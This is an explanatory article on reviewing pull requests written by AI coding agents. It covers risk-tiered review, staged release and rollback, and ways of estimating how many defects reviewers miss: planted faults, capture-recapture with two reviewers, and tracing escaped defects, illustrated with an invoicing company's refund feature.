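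Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that the company reverted 0.53% of back-end changes written by AI and 5.39% of those written by people. AI and people may have been doing different work, which could explain some or all of this tenfold difference. Intercom also argues that human review doesn't guarantee safety, because people had approved every product change that caused an outage. But if every change needed human approval at the time, people would have approved all of those changes however good they were at reviewing.

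Other companies mainly report speed. Bates reports in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* that Customer.io cut its merge time from 3.5 hours to 33 minutes, with no production incidents after 500 AI approvals. Wang (2026) reports in *Code review bottlenecks* that engineers at Assembled merged 2.4 times as many pull requests as before they had agents, and 3.5 times as many large ones. The automated reviewer rarely approved the large ones, but people probably had more time to review them. At Vercel, the wait for a first review of large, high-risk changes similarly fell from 24.7 hours to 9.0.

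None of these companies reports assigning changes to human or automated review at random, and several sell AI products. Their results support focusing human review on riskier changes, but they are weak evidence that the changes no human reviewed are free of hidden defects.

Grading changes by risk can also do harm if reviewers trust a wrong grade. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which reviewers checked draft briefs for clients. When they were told the error rate was 3% but it was really 30%, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of the briefs. When they were told the true rate, they always looked something up and let no wrong figures through. The reviewers were probably AI models, since they worked from a prompt, but a "low risk" label could plausibly make a person less careful too.

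The way Vercel introduced its risk labels is worth copying. At first the labels didn't affect anyone's work, and the company spent about three weeks correcting the model's mistakes. Engineers could then see the labels and dispute them. Only then did Vercel stop requiring human approval for changes labelled low-risk, and it had decided beforehand to end the rollout if the revert rate reached three times its usual level.

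### A time budget

The following figures are invented. Suppose a company's agents produce 100 changes a week, and people spend this long reviewing them:

| Tier | Changes | Minutes per change | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording and style | 60 | 3 | 3 |
| Behaviour in the browser | 25 | 15 | 6.25 |
| Server logic and stored data | 12 | 40 | 8 |
| Sign-in, permissions, payments, migrations and secrets | 3 | 120 | 6 |
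| Total | 100 | | 23.25 |

Spending 40 minutes on every change would take about 67 hours, nearly three times the 23.25 hours, and would still give the top tier only a third of the time it needs. Dividing the 23.25 hours equally would give each change 14 minutes, which is more than four times what a spelling correction needs but about an eighth of what a change to refunds needs.

The saving depends on most changes being harmless. If seven of the 60 wording changes had been payment or permission changes, the total review time would rise to about 37 hours. A tired team might be tempted to leave those seven in the lowest tier and review each for only three minutes.

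Automated checks cost money too. According to GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?*, the open-source project AutoGPT has a testing system that starts eight agents, runs the whole application and uploads screenshots. The system is so expensive that the project uses it only on very small or very large pull requests. If the invoicing company has to limit how often it uses its browser agent, it should ration it by tier, because a medium-sized change to refunds needs testing more than a large change to the help pages.

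### Should a person read all the code?

Some engineers object to any tier in which nobody reads the code. Greg Foster of Graphite, which makes code-review software, says that "code that's never actually read or understood by a fellow human" is a huge risk. Osmani, who quotes him, adds that somebody may have to repair the application at two in the morning, which is much harder if nobody has understood it. Someone who reads the code can also find faults before anyone has thought of a test for them. For example, the second routine for adding up the takings always gave the right total, and the trouble it would cause later could be seen only by reading the code.

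This position assumes that hidden defects leave signs in the code and that reviewers have the time and skill to notice them. The first assumption is often true, but the second is doubtful when there are too many changes. Vercel found that people had approved more than half of its pull requests without a comment, and 18% in under five minutes. When a rule requires someone to read every change, reviewers can easily end up approving changes they haven't read.

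Others would judge the software by what it does. Osmani quotes the developer Peter Steinberger, who says "I don't read much code anymore" and looks only at key parts. Osmani also describes Kun Chen, who works alone and ships about 40 pull requests a day. Chen writes detailed plans before his agents start, and an automated gate checks their code before it merges. Aviator's *How to Review AI-Generated Pull Requests at Scale (Best Practices for 2026)* recommends skimming harmless changes and testing behaviour on a preview deployment against criteria people approved in advance. Aviator sells a tool that does this.

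Their position assumes that a hidden defect will either fail an existing test or do little enough harm that the company can repair it later. Tests can be better than reading when the rules are clear, as in the engineer's ten tests with different accounts. But nobody writes a test for a requirement they haven't thought of, and Osmani points out that AI reviewers rarely notice such gaps either.

Adding a second AI reviewer helps if it differs from the first. Osmani describes an engineer who ran four review tools on 146 pull requests. Of the 617 places in the code that they flagged, 93.4% were flagged by only one tool. Some of those were probably false alarms, but the result suggests that any single tool overlooks a lot. Models from the same family may overlook the same things, so their agreement is less reassuring than it seems.

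The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Aviator also wants people to concentrate on sign-in, payments and anything hard to undo. By June 2026, Osmani had concluded that people can no longer read every line, but he still wanted a person to review the parts where a mistake would be serious. Fully automatic merging was still unusual in public projects. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) found only 54 merges that automation had authorised among the agents' pull requests it studied.

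The disagreement is over how many serious defects remain in changes that look harmless and pass their tests, and how many of those someone reading the code would find. The companies' revert rates can't settle this, because they count only defects that someone has found. At the invoicing company, an engineer would waste time reading every spelling correction, but merging unread refund code would be reckless. The server tier is the hardest to decide, but requiring an engineer to read those diffs is sensible for now, because a wrong late fee can look normal on the screen.

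### Gradual release and rollback

People who rely on testing behaviour also rely on limiting and undoing the harm from whatever the tests miss. A gradual release gives a change to a few customers first, then to more if nothing goes wrong. Meta releases changes in stages, and its engineers watch the logs so they can quickly roll back (restore the previous version). At Intercom, code reaches production an average of 12 minutes after merging, and the engineer who shipped it has to watch it go live.

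The engineer merges the refund button and approves its release, with a feature flag that turns it on for 20 of the company's 2,000 customers. The back end checks the flag too. He also limits total refunds to £500 a day and compares the application's records with the payment provider's each morning.

A small release is much better at limiting harm than at finding rare defects. Suppose one refund in 200 goes wrong, and each customer issues two refunds a week. Releasing the refund button to everyone would affect about 20 clients in the first week. Releasing it to 20 customers would produce 40 refunds, with only an 18% chance (1 − 0.995⁴⁰) that at least one goes wrong, so a first week without a failure is weak evidence that refunds are safe.

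Before the release, the engineer also writes down how to undo it. Turning off the flag stops new refunds at once. Restoring the previous build takes a few minutes and works only because the agent's migration adds a refund status that the old code can ignore. If the migration had renamed or deleted something the old code needs, the old build would fail. It is safer to add the new structure first and delete the old one in a later release, when the company no longer needs to be able to restore the old build.

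Neither step returns money that has already gone to the wrong client. The old build would also show refunded invoices as paid, so the plan includes a list of every refund issued since the release and names the person who will contact the customers. The engineer tries the whole plan on a preview, then turns the button on for the first 20 customers.

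## Measuring how much a review gate misses

Three months later, the refund button is on for every customer, and the product owner has reviewed another 100 changes in their previews and approved 82. The engineer wants to know how many defects she missed. He can't work that out from her approval rate, because approving a faulty change leaves the same record as approving a sound one.

If 20 of 100 changes are defective, a reviewer could approve 82 changes and miss 40% of the defects. Someone who rejected 18 changes at random would also approve 82, but would miss 82% of the defects on average.

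A rising approval rate is just as hard to interpret. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests. The reviewers' approval rate rose from 30.1% in earlier reviews to 36.8% in later ones, and they wrote fewer comments. The researchers suspect that reviewers got used to approving. One of their reasons is that approvals of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell. But they had no measure of the code's quality, and better code from the agents could also explain both changes.

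To estimate how many defects a reviewer misses, the company has to learn about defects from something other than the reviewer's verdict. It can plant defects, compare what two reviewers find, or trace the defects that turn up in production.

### Planting known defects

In 1972, Mills proposed planting faults in software to estimate how many real defects remained, as Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997) recount in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*. If testers find 60% of the planted faults and nine real defects, those nine are presumably about 60% of the real ones too. That makes about 15 real defects, six of which nobody has found. The estimate requires that testers not know about the planted faults and that those faults resemble real ones, according to Cameron (2013) in *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*.

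The engineer plants 20 defects, one per change, and mixes these changes into the product owner's ordinary reviews. He builds their previews from a separate copy of the repository with no connection to production. Blocking the defective commits by hash in the main repository would be less safe, because merging a branch as a single new commit gives the same code a new hash. The product owner receives each preview link and request in the usual form. She knows that some changes contain planted defects, but not which ones. This may make her more careful than usual, so the test may underestimate how many defects she normally misses, but secretly testing a colleague would be worse.

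Before sending a preview, the engineer has to check that the planted defect is present. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) describes a good way to do this for an experiment on 30 pull requests, five of them without defects. The researchers wrote a test for each planted defect before opening the pull request, then confirmed that the test detected the defect in the changed version and not in the original.

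The engineer also needs to include sound changes, to count false alarms, and should count a catch only if the reviewer reports the planted defect. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) shows why, using 65 defects planted in AI-written scientific code and 69 changes without planted defects. An AI reviewer rejected 46 of the 47 defects that reached it, but two of those rejections were for something other than the planted defect. It also rejected 40 of the 69 other changes, mostly for real weaknesses, so some of the changes meant to be sound had faults too.

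### What 12 catches out of 20 show

The product owner catches 12 of the 20 planted defects, or 60%. With so few defects, luck could have raised or lowered that figure considerably. A 95% Wilson interval gives the range of true catch rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. For a catch rate p among n planted defects, with z = 1.96, its limits are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

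With p = 0.6 and n = 20, the interval for her catch rate runs from about 39% to 78%, so her miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 61%. If she caught 48 of 80 planted defects, the interval for her catch rate would narrow to between 49% and 70%. Halving the interval's width therefore takes about four times as many defects.

The total also hides a large difference between classes:

| Class of planted defect | Planted | Caught | 95% interval for the catch rate |
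|---|---|---|---|
| Control that does nothing | 5 | 5 | 57–100% |
| Wrong amount | 5 | 4 | 38–96% |
| Another page not updated | 5 | 3 | 23–88% |
| Missing permission check | 5 | 0 | 0–43% |
| Total | 20 | 12 | 39–78% |

The intervals for single classes are wide, but the last class is still clearly a problem, especially since the page gives the reviewer no sign of such a fault. She would have scored 90% if the engineer had planted only dead controls and wrong amounts. A company can make its gate look better or worse by changing the mix of planted faults, so it should report each class separately.

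AI reviewers' results also depend heavily on the kind of defect. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), an AI model caught five textbook bugs, such as a mistake in the leap-year rule, in every run. For bugs that required knowledge of a particular field, its detection rate ranged from 0% to 100%. In all five reviews of one function, the model criticized the function's assumption about sorting, missed its incorrect interpolation method, and declared the code correct.

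Planted defects may also differ from real ones. Briand and colleagues cite Musa's objection that planted defects are much easier to find, which would make the measured miss rate too low. The engineer can reduce this problem by copying mistakes that the agent has actually made. Because the product owner already knows about the refund faults, the engineer plants the same kinds of faults in other features. For example, he changes the code so that cancelling an invoice updates the invoice but not the client's statement.

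### Experiments with people

The most useful recent experiment is reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), in which 36 people each used a coding agent to complete six short Python tasks. In two of each person's tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks didn't reveal. The researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

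Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which results were available, or 39%. The rate ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, which is another reason not to rely on an average. The seven participants who called themselves advanced programmers fixed 57%, and the six who called themselves beginners fixed 17%, but these groups are small. Participants who often delegated work to agents did no better than the others.

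Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their success. In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Participants spent an average of 5.8 minutes on tasks they got wrong and 10.8 minutes on tasks they got right. The extra time may have helped them find the defect, but they also needed time to fix it.

The engineer waits until the end to give the product owner her results, because telling her about each missed defect straight away could make her unusually alert during the next review. In the experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task with an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These groups were small and worked on different tasks.

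Other experiments with planted faults are less useful for estimating how many faults reviewers miss. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) found that AI models caught many more inserted bugs than human contractors did, but noted that the contractors didn't represent the best possible human performance. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues put faults into code that 32 practitioners reviewed, but deliberately didn't score whether the practitioners found them. The study measured eye movements instead, and found that the practitioners looked longer at code labelled as AI-generated.

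People in all these experiments worked from code. None measured how many planted defects people miss when reviewing a running preview, so a company can't take a miss rate for preview review from this research.

### Two independent reviewers

Planting defects takes work, so a company may prefer to estimate misses from the real defects its reviewers find. Biologists estimate the number of animals in an area by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked animals appear in a second catch. Basin adapted this method, called capture-recapture, for use with two software testers in 1973, according to Briand and colleagues. In 1992, Eick and colleagues applied it to inspections, in which several people separately search a document for defects.

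Suppose the product owner and the bookkeeper review the same group of previews without talking to each other. The product owner finds 12 defects and the bookkeeper finds 10, including six that the product owner also found. The bookkeeper has therefore found six of the product owner's 12, or half. If she has also found half of all the defects, her 10 imply a total of 20. In general, if the reviewers find a and b defects, with m in common, the estimated total is:

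N = ab/m = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together they have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different defects, so about four remain. This estimate depends heavily on which reports are judged to describe the same defect. If "the takings are wrong" and "the refund isn't deducted" turn out to be two defects, only five are in common, the estimated total rises from 20 to 24, and the number remaining rises from four to seven. Even if every report is matched correctly, chance can change the estimate a lot with numbers this small. Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, rightly recommend reporting an interval instead of a single number. For the original counts of 12, 10 and six, a common approximation gives a total between 16, the number already found, and about 25.

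#### Why the estimate is usually too low

The formula works if the reviewers search independently and every defect is equally easy to find. Defects are not equally easy to find for two people who use only the preview. Suppose the changes also contain ten missing permission checks, which neither reviewer can see. The reviewers still find 12 and 10 defects with six in common, so the estimate is still 20. But there are now 30 defects, and 14 remain unfound instead of four. Adding more reviewers who use only the preview wouldn't reveal the missing permission checks.

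The estimate can be badly wrong even if each reviewer has at least some chance of finding each defect. Suppose there are 20 easy defects, which each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding, and 20 hard ones, which each has a 10% chance of finding. On average, each reviewer finds 20 defects, and they have 16.4 in common, nearly all of them easy. The formula then gives a total of about 24 defects instead of 40. This implies that the reviewers together missed fewer than one, when they actually missed more than 16. A large overlap can therefore mean either that they found nearly everything or that they found the same easy defects.

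If one reviewer uses the preview and the other reads the diff, each may find defects the other can't see. This improves the review, but it can make the estimate of missed defects too high, because the reviewers may find few of the same defects even when together they find almost all of them.

#### Tests of the method

Briand and colleagues tested six versions of the method on requirements documents whose defects they already knew. The inspectors were software professionals at a NASA centre. The estimates were generally too low, and no version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With four or five, the best versions, which allow some defects to be harder to find than others, were typically off by 5% to 16%.

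El Emam and Laitenberger (2001), in *Evaluating capture-recapture models with two inspectors*, were more optimistic about using only two people. They found that the estimate led to better decisions about repeating an inspection than a policy of never repeating one. But they tested it on simulated inspections, and it worked well when its assumptions held, which is often not the case in practice. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam (1995), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, likewise attribute low estimates to unmet assumptions, and propose correcting the estimates using past experience. In a later experiment on code, Runeson and Wohlin (1998) found that such a correction significantly improved the estimates.

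Recent data on AI reviewers provide another test of the formula. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected 1,000 bugs from open-source projects. People had found about half during review and the rest after merging. The best AI reviewer found about 719, including 398 of the roughly 500 that people had found during review. The formula estimates a total of 500 × 719 / 398, or about 903 bugs, 10% below the known total. The real shortfall is probably larger, since the collection can't include bugs that nobody found.

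For the invoicing company, an estimate from two reviewers is most useful as a warning. If it suggests that many defects remain, someone should look again, but a low estimate gives the company no information about permissions.

### Defects that reach production

An escaped defect is a defect that passes every gate and turns up in production. The refund button's first appeared during the first week of its gradual release, when a client complained about being reminded to pay an £80 invoice that the florist had just refunded. The nightly reminder job picks every invoice whose status isn't "Paid", so it treated "Refunded" invoices as unpaid.

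The engineer records the commit that introduced the fault, its risk tier, the gates it passed, the dates of release and discovery, and how the company found out. The change was in the top tier and passed all its gates, but none of them ran the nightly job.

He has to find the right commit himself because the usual automatic method, SZZ, would pick the wrong one. SZZ finds the commit that last edited the lines a repair changed. Here the repair is in the reminder job, which the engineer wrote two years ago and the agent never touched. SZZ also fails when a repair only adds lines, such as a missing permission check, because there is no earlier edit to trace. Yang and colleagues used SZZ, had an AI model check 1,168 of the matches, and kept only 736.

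If the feature used to work, the engineer can instead open old previews at their commit URLs to find the first one with the fault. He can search 64 builds in six tests by testing the middle build and discarding half each time. If the service has deleted the old previews, he can rebuild them.

Counting later bug fixes without tracing their causes is easier but can mislead. He and colleagues found that developers at one company were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix in the week after merging an AI-written pull request than after merging other pull requests. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, which earlier defects shouldn't cause. The developers were busier overall, so the extra fixes weren't good evidence of extra defects.

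#### Late reports and silent faults

Escaped defects take time to appear, so recent changes look better than they are. Suppose each month of a company's releases contains eight escaped defects, and users report two of them within a month and six of them within six months. At the end of September, the company knows of six from March and two from August, although the review gate missed the same number in both months. The company should compare changes at the same age, for example by counting only defects found within 60 days of release.

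Waiting longer won't reveal every fault, because users report only those that bother them. A client who gets a reminder for a refunded invoice will complain, but one who receives the same refund twice may not. The plumber can't notice that the florist can read his invoices. The company has to look for such faults itself, so the engineer keeps checking against the payment provider's records each morning and also runs the permission tests in production with test accounts.

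The count still gives a useful minimum. If the gates caught 30 real defects and 10 more turned up in production, the miss rate was at least 25%. Comparing groups of changes is harder. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests contained bug-inducing commits less often than people's, although the difference was statistically significant only in the fourth quarter of development. Agents may have written better code, but they may also have had easier tasks or worked on features that fewer people used.

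### Changing the gate

The product owner missed all five permission faults, and telling her to look harder wouldn't help, so the engineer requires tests with several accounts for every change to server code, not just changes in the top tier. For the reminder fault, he adds a check that runs the nightly job in the preview whenever a change adds an invoice status. The change that caused the fault was already in the right tier, so moving such changes to another tier wouldn't have prevented it.

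Moving a type of change to a higher tier makes sense when that tier already has a gate that would have caught the escaped defects. Suppose three escaped defects came from changes to the date picker, which the company reviews as browser behaviour. Each defect saved the wrong due date, so the late-fee routine charged clients too early. The server tier's tests of exact amounts would have caught all three, so changes to the date picker should move to that tier.

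A review step that finds nothing may be useless, or there may have been nothing to find. In three months, reading the browser's console hasn't revealed any defect that the product owner hadn't already seen on the page. To test the step, the engineer plants ten faults that produce console errors, and the console again reveals nothing she hadn't seen. With only ten faults, the 95% interval for how often it would reveal something new still reaches 28%. The engineer would keep the step if it took one minute, but it takes ten because the product owner has to ask him what the messages mean, so he drops it from her review.

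After changing a gate, the company should measure it again with new defects, because reviewers may recognise the old ones. A small test can easily be inconclusive. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, compared four versions of an AI review process on the same eight cases and concluded that the design was too small to show a difference. If one version catches five defects that another misses, and misses none that the other catches, chance alone would produce a result at least that lopsided 6.25% of the time, just above the usual 5% limit. With six such defects, the probability falls to about 3%.

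The engineer plants five new permission faults to test the required checks. The checks catch four but miss the fifth, which is in a new invoice-export feature that nobody had added to his permissions table.
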